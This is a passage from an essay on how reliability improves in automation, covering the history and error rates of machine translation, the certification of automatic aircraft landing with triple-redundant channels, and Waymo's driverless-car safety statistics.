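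If he was right, a rule-based translation program comes close to having endless tiny faults, and Bishop and Bloomfield found that reliability stops growing in that case.

Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if they occur at all, he argued, a machine translation presented as human quality needs a human editor to check it. He also thought people misjudged how much work was left. Suppose a twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible English versions, and a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four. Only 81 versions remain, so the job looks nearly done, but someone guessing among them would get the whole sentence right one time in 81. He called this mistake the "80% fallacy", a phrase he took from earlier writers. In his view, the last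 20% takes many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent stays out of reach.

His argument established that some translation requires knowledge of the world. He also claimed that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen", but this claim rested mostly on the lack of good ideas in 1960. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) was "quite certain" that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified translators, even on scientific text. But his longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), has a section on partly mechanized translation, which it treats as attainable soon.

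The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised artificial intelligence from the 1960s onwards, turned this into a general objection. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) he credited Bar-Hillel with naming the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating an early, limited success as the first step on a path that leads to the goal. Someone who climbs a hill has no reason to think that he will reach the sky if he keeps climbing. In the march of nines, by contrast, more work of the same kind does eventually reach the goal. Dostert had compared his demonstration to the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk, and that first step did lead to airliners. Early success alone therefore doesn't show whether a project will reach its goal.

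### What the ALPAC committee measured

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the three government bodies funding the research. Its members included Anthony Oettinger, a former machine translation researcher who had given up on the goal and already broadly agreed with Bar-Hillel's critique (Oettinger 1963). ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help, and that none was about to.

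The psychologist John Carroll ran the committee's main experiment. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated the intelligibility of three human and three machine translations of 144 sentences from a Russian book, using a nine-point scale. The human translations averaged 8.3, 8.2 and 7.4, and the machine translations 5.7, 5.5 and 4.7. A score of 5 meant that the reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones.

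In a separate test on physics texts, readers of raw machine output worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After human editors corrected the output, comprehension was still 13% lower.

The report also includes IBM's count of the corrections that editors made to four machine-translated articles, which ranged from 14 to 36 per hundred words. If each correction counts as one failed word, the systems were still below one nine (90%) of reliability per word twelve years after the demonstration had seemed perfect. Even at the lower correction rate, only about one twenty-word sentence in twenty would need no correction, assuming that errors fall independently. One system, given an article on space biology, produced "cages of different fabrics in culture" where the Russian meant cells of different tissues. The Russian words for "cell" and "tissue"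 also mean "cage" and "fabric", so this real document contained the same kind of ambiguity as Bar-Hillel's "pen" example.

ALPAC then estimated what it would cost a government office to have 11 million Russian words translated in a year:

| Method | Quality, as ALPAC judged it | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | good | $440,000 |
| Machine, corrected by people | fair | $400,000 |
| Contract translators | fair to good | $350,000 |
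| People using machine-made glossaries | excellent | $310,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service (part-time specialists) | fair | $240,000 |
| Machine, uncorrected | unsatisfactory | over $80,000 |

Uncorrected output was by far the cheapest, but it takes longer to read, and the committee charged for the reader's time. Per thousand words, the part-time specialists cost $21.60 and the machine $7.63, a saving of $13.97. The committee assumed that raw output took twice as long to read, which added 0.08 hours at $10 an hour, or $0.80 for each reader. With *N* readers the saving is therefore

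13.97 − 0.80 × N,

which reaches zero between 17 and 18 readers. One agency routinely made 175 copies of a translation.

That calculation is questionable because it assumes that one person reads each copy in full, and it takes the doubled reading time from Carroll's experiment. With the 21% slowdown from the other test, the break-even point rises to between 65 and 85 readers. That is still well below 175, so the committee's conclusion still holds for widely circulated documents if people read them.

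The committee also found no shortage of translators. The part-time service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 a month. The committee recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science and spending the money meant for translation on practical improvements such as faster production, better reference works and tests of quality.

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, accepts that the translations were poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical, but objects to how it made its case. The committee printed the 1954 sentences beside recent output and remarked that the older ones were more readable, although the 1954 program was built for sixty sentences and the recent ones were general systems, two of them still experimental, working on unprepared text. It considered only the US government's need to read Russian and ignored commerce. In its trial of correcting machine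 output, eight translators found the work harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, yet the main report quoted at length one translator who disliked it. Hutchins also thinks the government had spent closer to $12 or $13 million than the $20 million given in the report.

Substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years. The report wasn't the only reason, since Georgetown's money had run out in 1963 and other projects had closed before the committee reported. The obstacle Bar-Hillel had identified also remained. Locke (1975) still wrote in *Machine Translation* that computers could not predict meaning.

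### How translation became useful

The first successes came from restricting the kind of text to be translated. From 1977, a Canadian program called Météo translated weather forecasts from English into French. Forecasts use few words in few patterns, so the "pen" problem rarely arises, and human translators handled the sentences that the program couldn't analyse. Météo had a narrow operating domain, in the sense used for vehicles.

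Elsewhere, people remained part of the translation process. ALPAC had praised a German military office where a computer printed a glossary of each document's technical terms in the order they appeared. Translators who had a glossary made a third fewer errors, and those without one took 66% longer on average. Correcting machine output, which ALPAC had counted as proof of failure, later became ordinary commercial work.

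Around 1990 researchers at IBM stopped writing rules and began estimating probabilities from existing translations, chiefly the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* that maximised

P(e) × P(f | e).

The first factor is how likely *e* is as English, and the second is how likely a translator would be to produce *f* from it. Both are estimated by counting, so nobody has to list the meanings of "pen". Google opened a public translation service based on statistical methods in 2006.

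Ten years later Google began replacing its older translation system with a neural network, which learns from translated text to produce each word using the whole source sentence and the words already written. In a test on isolated, simple sentences, Google's engineers reported that human judges found 60% fewer errors on average than with the older system. That is a large improvement for one change of method, but it amounts to 0.4 of a nine, where a full nine is a tenfold reduction in errors.

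Large language models have since gone further and can use whole documents as context. They can generally translate the toy-box story correctly, but this is weak evidence of their ability because the example is famous and probably appears in the text they learned from. The organisers of the field's main annual competition deliberately chose difficult texts in 2025 and titled their findings "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Translation quality still varies a good deal between languages and tends to be worst for those with little translated text to learn from.

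Much of the time, people use machine translation where errors do little harm. A traveller reading a menu or a buyer reading reviews can put up with a wrong word, and would never have paid a translator. Machine translation has been reliable enough for those uses for years. People still check the output when a mistake could do serious harm. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring a qualified human translator to review machine translations when the text is critical to a patient's rights or benefits, or when accuracy is essential.

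Checking may even have become harder as quality has improved. An editor who reads "cages of different fabrics" knows at once that something is wrong. Bar-Hillel worried about errors that are harder to spot. A word that almost always has one meaning in chemistry papers might occasionally have another, and the machine would then produce a sentence that makes sense but is false. An editor can catch such an error only by checking the original, and fluent systems make few obvious ones.

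Researchers mostly bypassed the long tail that Bar-Hillel described. Much of the necessary knowledge came from text, through a method he hadn't considered, and nobody wrote the encyclopedia or worked through the exceptions rule by rule. But the new method took more than thirty years to arrive and decades more to mature, while Dostert had forecast five years at most. Human editors are also still part of the work where Bar-Hillel said they would be needed.

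## Automatic aircraft landing: a gap that was closed

Automatic landing also took decades to become useful, even though airliners today use essentially the same method that a British research unit demonstrated in July 1950. Airlines did not get approval to land this way routinely in thick fog until 22 years after that demonstration. Much of that time went into making failures rare enough and convincing regulators that they were.

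Early forecasts were optimistic here too. In October 1930, the Farnborough engineer F. W. Meredith told the Royal Aeronautical Society that "Air transport in fog is immediately practicable: but it involves an element of risk", according to The Spectator's *Fog Landings for Airliners*.

The first wholly automatic landing took place near Dayton, Ohio, on 23 August 1937. Kirtland Air Force Base's *This Week in History* confirms the date. Captains Carl Crane and George Holloman of the US Army Air Corps led the work. They adapted old equipment and paid for some of the materials themselves, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *First Automatic Airplane Landing*.

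Radio-Craft's *Short-Wave Radio Lands Army Plane Without Human Aid!* (1937) describes an automatic landing system. The pilot flew to a set altitude within 20 miles of the field and closed a switch. The aircraft then homed on a line of radio trucks leading to the runway, retuning its receiver to the next truck as it passed over each one. After the last truck, it descended at a fixed rate until it touched the ground. The aircraft landed this way twice within an hour, and later carried outside observers.

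The system did not perform a flare, the manoeuvre in which a pilot raises the nose just above the runway to soften the landing. A small, slow cargo plane could land without one, but a heavy airliner touching down at its normal descent rate of 10 to 15 feet per second would risk breaking its undercarriage.

### How the landing is flown

An instrument landing system (ILS) sends two radio beams from beside the runway. The localizer shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the centre line, and the glide slope shows whether it is too high or too low. *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques* describes the landing sequence that Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) developed. The autopilot follows the glide slope down to between 100 and 150 feet, holds the aircraft's attitude steady to about 50 feet, and then begins the flare.

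| Stage | Full automatic landing | The 1937 system |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | follows the localizer and glide slope | homed on radio trucks, then held a fixed rate of descent |
| Flare | uses a radio altimeter, which measures height by reflecting radio waves off the ground | none |
| Alignment in a crosswind | turns the nose to point along the runway | none described |
| Touchdown and roll-out | closes the throttles and steers along the centre line | idled the engine and applied the brakes |

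BLEU was formed in 1945 and 1946. Taylor (1945), in *Automatic Blind Landing*, described BLEU's approach as a "long term attack" that wouldn't affect airlines for some years. The museum site that reproduces the article dates it to April 1948, which seems more likely than 1945 given how many trials the article reports.

The unit's flare used one equation. If *H* is the height above the runway and *k* is a constant, the autopilot keeps

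H + k × (dH/dt) = 0.

The rate of descent is then H/k, so the aircraft sinks more slowly as it gets lower, along an exponential curve. Taylor found that a *k* of about 4.5 seconds worked best. The curve never quite reaches zero height, so in practice it has to level off slightly below the runway. If it levels off nine feet below, an aircraft descending at 12.5 feet per second starts its flare at 47 feet and touches down about eight seconds later at 2 feet per second.

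Direction was harder because buildings reflected and bent the beams. Taylor reported an average error of 21 yards from the centre line in a hundred automatic approaches. If errors of that size had lasted to the ground, roughly a third of the landings would have missed a runway 50 yards wide. The unit therefore laid magnetic cables on either side of the runway for the aircraft to follow at the end. Charnley's *Blind Landing* described a system that used ILS for the approach, then the cables and a radio altimeter. Few airports had room for mile-long cables, and automatic landing became practical for airlines only when better ILS aerials replaced the cables in the early 1960s.

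BLEU first demonstrated the combined system on 3 July 1950, in a small de Havilland Devon. By October 1958, BLEU had made more than 2,000 automatic landings, mostly in larger aircraft. All the main functions worked, but the system had only a single channel, meaning one set of sensors, computers and controls with no backup. Even if all those landings had been perfect, they would only have supported a failure rate below about one in 670 under the 3/p rule.

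### One fatal accident in ten million landings

Britain's Air Registration Board required the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing to be less than one in ten million, which is a reliability of seven nines per landing. It issued a working document on the requirements in 1961, four years before the first automatic touchdown with airline passengers aboard. By the usual account, the Board set the limit there because pilots landing normally had about one fatal accident in a million landings, and it wanted the automatic system to be ten times safer.

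Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains that conventional requirements were too constraining for aircraft systems with so many connections and dependencies. Regulators began to specify a level of safety instead, and designers had to show by analysis that their systems met it.

The designer divides the target among the autopilot, the radio receivers, the power supplies, the ground beams, and the chance that a system with no faults lands too far from its aiming point in a gust. Throndsen's *Lockheed L-1011 Avionic Flight Control Redundant Systems* gives one glide-slope receiver's share as a probability of less than one in a billion that both its outputs are wrong at a critical moment without warning.

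Regulators later applied the same method to whole aircraft. Guidance quoted in Daniels's *Difference between software reliability and astrology* allows system failures to cause one catastrophe in ten million flight hours. It assumes that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divides the allowance equally among them, so each may occur once in a billion hours. The guidance states that the figure of a hundred is arbitrary. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each at its limit, would have three times the allowed rate of catastrophes.

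The target also depends on what happens if the system isn't used. An airliner that can't land in fog can usually fly to another airport, so automatic landing has to be very safe to be worth allowing. According to The Air Current, Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over when a pilot is incapacitated, so it would be well worth having even if it saved only nine such flights in ten.

### Three channels and a vote

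A single channel couldn't meet the target, and it also conflicted with a long-standing requirement, cited in *Planning for super safety*, that no single failure may have a catastrophic effect. Two channels can reveal a fault by disagreeing, but the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. With three, the system can disconnect the one that differs from the other two and continue the landing.

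Suppose that each channel fails once in 10,000 landings, and that any landing in which control is lost is fatal. One channel alone then causes a fatal accident in one landing in 10,000, a thousand times the permitted rate. With three independent channels, control is lost only if at least two fail in the same landing. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is about

3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 in 100 million,

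or one landing in 33 million. That is three times better than the target, from parts that are individually a thousand times too unreliable.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that strikes all three at once, such as a shared power fault or a design error. The probability of such a failure is

0.01 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a million.

Adding the independent failures barely changes the result. The system now fails ten times as often as the target allows and about 34 times as often as the first calculation predicted. More channels don't help, because the shared cause disables them too. These channels can meet the target only if no more than about 0.07% of their failures have a shared cause. Engineers therefore give each channel its own sensors, wiring and power, and look for anything that still connects them.

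Voting helps most against components that break at random. The early systems consisted largely of electronics and moving parts, and engineers could measure how often each part failed and combine the rates. But three identical channels contain the same design errors, which voting can't catch. Knight and Leveson found that even separately written programs tend to fail together.

The target is also easier to meet because the dangerous period is short. If a failure can be fatal only during the last 30 seconds, a single channel needs to average 83,000 hours between failures. Three independent channels, all working when those seconds begin, need to average only 46 hours each. Throndsen reports about 1,000 hours for one channel of the L-1011's yaw stabiliser, which is far too few for a single-channel system but far more than a three-channel system needs.

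### From the first passengers to routine use

The Air Registration Board approved automatic flares in British European Airways' Trident on 3 June 1965. On 10 June, eighty passengers flying into Heathrow were on the first scheduled flight to touch down automatically, according to *Ear-to-ground* (1965). The equipment had two channels and controlled only the vertical part of the landing, so the pilot still had to steer. It did not yet allow landing in dense fog.

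Regulators approved automatic landing by category. In Category I, the pilot must see the runway by a height of 200 feet, and in Category II by 100 feet. In Category IIIa, the aircraft can touch down before the pilot sees enough to land by hand, although the early rules still required about 200 metres of visibility along the runway. The Trident received its Category II certificate in 1968, according to *Aircraft Engineering and Aerospace Technology*.

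Accounts differ over the first landing in real fog. MiGFlug's *Hawker Siddeley Trident* dates the Trident's to 4 November 1966. Another history says 1964, which is hard to believe because the Board hadn't yet approved even the automatic flare. A text quoted in the forum thread *Trident Autoland* claims that the French airline Air Inter operated the first commercial flight to land in Category IIIa conditions, on 9 January 1969. The 1966 and 1969 claims can both be true if the Trident was on a trial flight.

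The American regulator certified Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar in April 1972, including for Category IIIa landings. BEA's Tridents, which by then had three channels, reached a similar standard at around the same time. Each TriStar operator still had to prove that it could use and maintain the system, partly by comparing actual component failure rates with those assumed in Lockheed's analysis. Throndsen reported that one airline had done so so far, and that there was still too little experience to verify how often the full system would be available.

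The Vickers VC10 never got that far. British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) chose two autopilots, each with its own monitor, so that a fault in one would pass control to the other. Lumsden explains in *Autoland Development for the VC10* that the designers had isolated the two autopilots to reduce faults that affected both. But when the first disconnected, the second was often slightly out of step, and the resulting jolt made the second disconnect as well.

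Many of the disconnects were false alarms, and the engineers gradually reduced them. The aircraft received Category II approval in 1969, but its disconnect rate was never acceptable for Category III. Lumsden adds that it took too long to find out whether each modification had worked.

British Airways, BOAC's successor, gave up on automatic landing for the VC10 in 1973. The Trident had also suffered from false disconnects, but its makers eventually cured them, which showed that the technical problem could be solved. The Trident's operator had more reason to persist because it flew around foggy northern Europe, while many of the VC10s went to Africa and Asia. By 1980 Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service, whereas the VC10s had made about 3,500 before their programme ended. BOAC used the system too little to justify the cost.

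### Why engineers could close the gap

An automatic landing is a small task. The aircraft approaches a runway whose position never changes, along a path that air traffic controllers keep clear, with trained pilots watching the instruments. On the TriStar, if a required part failed above an "alert height" of 100 feet, the crew abandoned the landing and climbed away. The system had to complete the landing despite a failure only if the failure happened below that height.

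The approval also excluded difficult conditions, as driverless taxi operators later excluded difficult weather and roads. The VC10 was cleared for winds up to 25 knots, which covered more than 98% of the winds at Heathrow, and for airfields up to 6,000 feet above sea level. When the wind was stronger, BOAC could send the aircraft elsewhere.

Within those limits, engineers could model the physics well. The VC10's makers measured how its controls responded, improved their models of turbulence and beam noise, and simulated large numbers of landings. They then used test flights mainly to check the predictions. The models weren't perfect, and the third aircraft tested floated too far down the runway before touching down. The makers had to reprogram the flare computer to tolerate differences between individual aircraft.

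Showing by testing alone that the system failed fatally no more than once in ten million landings would have taken about 30 million landings without a fatal failure. The Trident's 50,000 landings could support a rate of only one in about 17,000. The claim therefore depended on combining measured failure rates with an analysis of how failures could spread, which regulators accepted because the system was simple enough to analyse. Regulators had also set the target early, so the makers knew what they had to show and could choose the number of channels to meet it.

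The radio beam remained a common cause of failure, since three channels that are all working perfectly will still follow a bent localizer signal. According to *The necessity for all weather operations*, BLEU's superintendent, O. B. St. John, warned of interference with the beams shortly before the first wide-body airliners entered service, and expected the larger aircraft to make it worse.

German investigators examined such a case at Munich. On 3 November 2011, the pilots of a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 chose an automatic landing in good weather. The airport wasn't applying its fog procedures, under which controllers keep aircraft further apart so that they don't disturb the guidance beams. An aircraft taking off ahead of the 777 distorted the localizer signal, and the 777 banked left just above the runway. The pilots tried to abandon the landing, but the wheels were already on the ground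 and the go-around switch no longer worked. The 777 ran off the left side of the runway, then crossed back over it and stopped on the grass to the right. Nobody was hurt.

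## Waymo: from first drives in 2009 to driverless service in fifteen cities

A car in a city shares the road with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, whereas controllers clear the way for a landing airliner. Researchers nevertheless had cars steering themselves on public roads decades before anyone could hail a self-driving car.

### Demonstrations before 2009

Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, fitted a Mercedes van with cameras and computers. By 1987 it could drive itself at about 60 miles an hour on an empty stretch of autobahn. In 1995 his group took a later car about 1,000 miles between Munich and Denmark in ordinary traffic. The computer drove about 95% of the distance and once went 98 miles without help, but on average a person stepped in every five or six miles.

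In the same year, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan. A computer steered for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles, while the two men worked the accelerator and brake. The percentage doesn't measure how often they had to take the wheel, since the remaining 50 miles could have been one long detour or hundreds of short corrections.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, then held three races for driverless vehicles. In 2004, 15 vehicles started a 142-mile desert course, and the best covered 7.4 miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007, six of 11 starters completed about 60 miles through the streets of a disused air base, obeying traffic laws among other moving cars.

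### From ten routes to an empty driver's seat

Google hired several of the leading engineers from those races. In 2009 about a dozen of its staff, including Dmitri Dolgov, fitted a Toyota Prius with off-the-shelf sensors and a PC, according to The Michigan Engineer's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses “prescience and patience”*. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, asked the team to drive 100,000 miles on public roads and to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without the person at the wheel taking over. According to Summify, the team met both goals in about a year and a half.

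The engineers hadn't picked the routes, which made this a harder test than most demos, but they could repeat each route until the car got through. A car that needs help once every 50 miles on average has a 14% chance (e⁻²) of completing 100 miles without any. Even completing ten runs without help on the first attempt would only have supported a rate below one intervention per 333 miles, by the 3/p rule.

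In September 2012 California's governor signed a law on driverless cars at Google's headquarters. Brin said there that "you can count on one hand" the years until ordinary people could experience the technology. He was loosely right, because selected families in Phoenix began taking rides in April 2017. Those cars still had a safety driver at the wheel, ready to take over. The public couldn't hail a car without a safety driver until October 2020, eight years after his forecast.

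| Date | Step | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts the project | yes |
| 2010 | The team completes the ten routes | yes |
| October 2015 | Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rides alone in Austin | no |
| April 2017 | Selected families ride in Phoenix | yes |
| Late 2017 | Waymo, by then a separate company, tests empty-seat cars near Phoenix | no |
| December 2018 | Paid rides begin for selected customers in Phoenix | usually |
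| October 2020 | Driverless service opens to the public around Chandler, Arizona | no |
| June and November 2024 | San Francisco, then Los Angeles, opens to everyone | no |
| March and June 2025 | Austin and Atlanta open | no |
| February 2026 | First public riders in Dallas, Houston, Orlando and San Antonio, all on one day | no |
| September 2026 | Denver, San Diego and Tampa open | no |

Mahan's ride shows how little a single success can predict. He rode on public streets with nobody else in the car, so the system looked finished, but Waymo took five more years to offer such rides to the public.

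Waymo took about three years to get from its first tests near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat to a public service there, but later cities went much faster. On 8 July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon remove the safety drivers in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, at first carrying only employees. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that three of those cities were opening to the public by 2 September, bringing the total to 14. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, put the total at 15 in November.

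Waymo therefore seems to have avoided repeating most of its Phoenix work. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that the company thinks mainly in terms of operating domains, such as freeways, snow, fog and dense traffic, and then checks which cities fall inside them. A new city in a familiar domain needs some local data and validation. Snow affects everything from sensor heating to control on slippery roads, so it needs much more.

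### What filled the years

When his interviewer asked whether Waymo could have had a successful service in 2015, knowing what it knows now, Dolgov said no. He thought the later breakthroughs, mainly in AI, had been critical. So part of the delay came from methods that didn't exist yet, and a project starting today wouldn't have to wait for them. He thought it would still need to build, deploy and learn through several cycles.

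Each cycle roughly matched a generation of hardware. Waymo opened the service with the fourth generation, on Chrysler minivans, in Chandler, a suburb that he called medium to low in complexity. The software used many small AI models. For the fifth generation, on Jaguar cars, Waymo collected data across the country, made AI central to the software and started in the hardest parts of San Francisco and Phoenix. The sixth generation uses nearly the same software with simpler and much cheaper sensors.

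*Perception* means working out what is around the car. Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Cameras capture colour and detail but do badly in glare or darkness. Lidar gives precise shapes, and radar works better than either in fog and heavy rain. Dolgov described a bus in San Francisco that had stopped across part of an intersection. The Waymo car slowed down for a pedestrian hidden behind the bus, and Dolgov at first assumed the detection was noise. In fact, a few laser pulses had bounced under the bus and off the person's moving feet, and the software had learned that this faint pattern indicated a pedestrian.

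*Prediction* is hard because other people react to what the car does. A driver who sees the car edge forward may stop or speed up, so the software has to consider several possible futures and how the car's own move would affect each. Dolgov compared this to a conversation in body language.

Mapping reduces how much the car has to work out while driving. Waymo surveys streets in detail beforehand, and the car compares what it sees with the map. The map stops helping where the road no longer matches it, for example when a crew closes a lane overnight.

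The car also needs *fallback behaviour* for when a part fails or the software can't find a safe way forward. Waymo duplicates the steering, brakes, power supply and computing so that the car can still stop after one failure. Fallback is usually easier for a car, which can pull over, than for an airliner just above the runway, which has to finish its landing. The car loses that advantage when the only place to stop is a freeway lane or the path of a fire engine.

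Rare situations didn't turn up on the road often enough for engineers to wait for them, so they staged them. *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars* (Madrigal, 2017) describes a closed course on a former air base in California where staff acted out awkward encounters. Other staff turned recorded encounters into simulations and varied the speeds and positions thousands of times. Waymo's software drove 2.5 billion simulated miles in 2016, compared with about 3 million on real roads. Simulated miles are valuable for finding faults, but engineers can't simply add them to the count for the 3/p rule, because they cover only situations that somebody recorded or thought of, in a world that behaves as the simulator's builders expect.

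Before its cars had driven enough miles for crash statistics, Waymo also used historical crashes as evidence. Scanlon and colleagues (2021) at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler and simulated each one with the software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This result is impressive, but the method tests the software only on accidents that humans cause. Waymo (2023) still relied on studies of this kind when it reported on its first million miles with nobody at the wheel, during which its cars had two collisions serious enough to report to the police.

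### A driver, a simulator and a critic

By 2026 Waymo had automated much of this cycle. Dolgov's description in the interview goes roughly as follows:

1. Waymo trains one large "foundation" model on driving, so that it learns how vehicles and people move and what good driving looks like.
2. Engineers adapt copies of it into three large "teacher" models. The driver chooses what to do, the simulator generates realistic traffic and the critic judges how well the driver did.
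3. Each teacher trains a smaller "student", because the teachers are too slow to run in a car or over millions of simulated miles.

The student driver is the model that runs in the car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains that one part of the model fuses sensor readings for quick reactions, while another, built on Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the next lane is clear, the quick part may find nothing in the way, but the slower part can recognise the fire and suggest turning round. The model then predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path, which a separate layer of software checks before the car follows it.

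The critic also searches the fleet's driving logs for poor behaviour. Waymo generates a better response to each case, trains the driver on it, tests the result in simulation and releases it after a safety review. This automates much of the work of reliability growth. But it works only for mistakes that the system detects, and all three models derive from the same foundation model. If that model has learned to classify some arrangement of cones as an open road, the driver could go through and the critic might not flag the mistake. Because the models share an origin, there is even less reason to treat them as independent than there was for the separately written programs that Knight and Leveson tested.

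Dolgov also described a much shorter way to build a driving system. An engineer can retrain a general vision-language model, which already connects pictures with text, to produce a path for the car. Waymo published a research system of this type, called EMMA. Dolgov said such a model drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions but remains "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless car needs.

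One reason is that the model learns from recordings of people driving. Competent drivers rarely get into bad positions, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. A small error puts the model in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where it's more likely to make another. Training in a simulator, where the model's mistakes affect what happens next and a critic scores the outcome, helps to fix this. Waymo also keeps explicit descriptions of objects, roads and signs inside the model, because they make simulation and checking more efficient than working from raw images alone.

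Dolgov gave no failure rates, so nobody can check how many orders of magnitude he meant. He also has an interest in people believing that the remaining work is hard. But his company built the quick version and didn't put it on the road without a driver, which gives his claim some support. In his view, each breakthrough in AI has drastically changed the early part of the curve but hasn't produced the rest.

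### How quickly did the nines arrive?

In the same interview, Dolgov repeated "the standard engineering rule of thumb that every next nine takes 10x more." Summify attributes the 1% estimate to his talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator, and the estimate doesn't appear in the interview.

The rule might describe labour, but it can't describe calendar time, because if the first nine took Google a year and a half, the next would have taken 15 years and the one after it 150. A dozen engineers working for a year and a half put in 18 person-years, so the next three nines would need 180, 1,800 and 18,000. A company of about 2,500 people, roughly Waymo's size in the early 2020s, could do the last of these in about seven years. If the rule is right, a project can gain nines at a steady pace only while its budget grows tenfold for each one.

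California collected some actual measurements. Companies testing with safety drivers had to report each disengagement, meaning an occasion when the driver took over or the software handed back control for safety reasons. These are some of Waymo's annual reports to the state, the first of them filed by Google:

| Reporting year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
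| 2015 | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2018 | 1,271,587 | 114 | 11,154 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 2,325,843 | 292 | 7,965 |

Between 2015 and 2020 the distance grew 24-fold. That is 1.4 nines in five years, or about three and a half years per nine, somewhat slower than the pace Karpathy recalled at Tesla. Over the same years, Waymo's total mileage on public roads grew about 15-fold, from 1.3 million to about 20 million. Reliability therefore rose a little faster than mileage, which is close to what Bishop and Bloomfield's theory predicts when each tenfold range of rarity contains the same number of faults. The match could easily be luck, since Waymo was also changing its methods and simulating billions of miles.

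In 2021 the figure fell by nearly three quarters. Waymo had greatly expanded testing in San Francisco with its fifth-generation cars, and the harder streets there exposed faults that had not appeared on easier ones. The numbers are rough because each company decided which takeovers counted. Waymo itself argued that disengagements were a poor measure of safety.

### RAND's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves by driving alone. Americans died in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company needs

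ln(20) ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) = 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just setting an upper limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't demonstrate safety by test driving before they put cars on sale, and that regulators would need other kinds of evidence.

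By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five metropolitan areas. Three months earlier, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) put the count at just over 220 million, so the fleet was adding about 4 million miles a week. If it kept that pace, it would have passed RAND's threshold of 275 million miles in July and 320 million before the end of September. RAND's assumption of a hundred-car fleet was the least realistic part of its calculation, because a fleet of 3,000 can drive 275 million miles in about sixteen months.

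Waymo has still not passed RAND's test, which allows no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that had slowed to turn, and another car then struck and killed him. Neither death seems to have been the Waymo's fault, but the national rate also counts deaths regardless of fault. With two deaths in 271 million miles, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate at 95% confidence is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the human rate that RAND used. The true rate may be far lower, but Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show that.

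Those miles were also driven by many versions of the software and more than one generation of car, and strictly speaking the count restarts with each one. If a version covers 35 million miles in two months and nothing goes wrong, that supports an incident rate below one in about 12 million miles. That limit is low enough to be useful for serious injuries but far too high to be useful for deaths.

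### Crash comparisons

Injuries are common enough to compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers. The latest large peer-reviewed study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the study's main results, including 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. The 85% figure was based on only two Waymo crashes, compared with about 13 expected for human drivers, so its 95% confidence interval was wide, from roughly 40% to 99%.

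Waymo's own figures through June 2026 cover nearly five times as many miles. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences the company publishes. The intervals are slightly too narrow because they leave out uncertainty in the human rate.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human drivers, expected | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
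| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo's researchers calculate the expected numbers from police crash records and traffic counts in the same cities, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They count any crash in which something touched a Waymo while it was in use, whoever caused it. For the middle row, they also assume that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raise the human rate to account for this.

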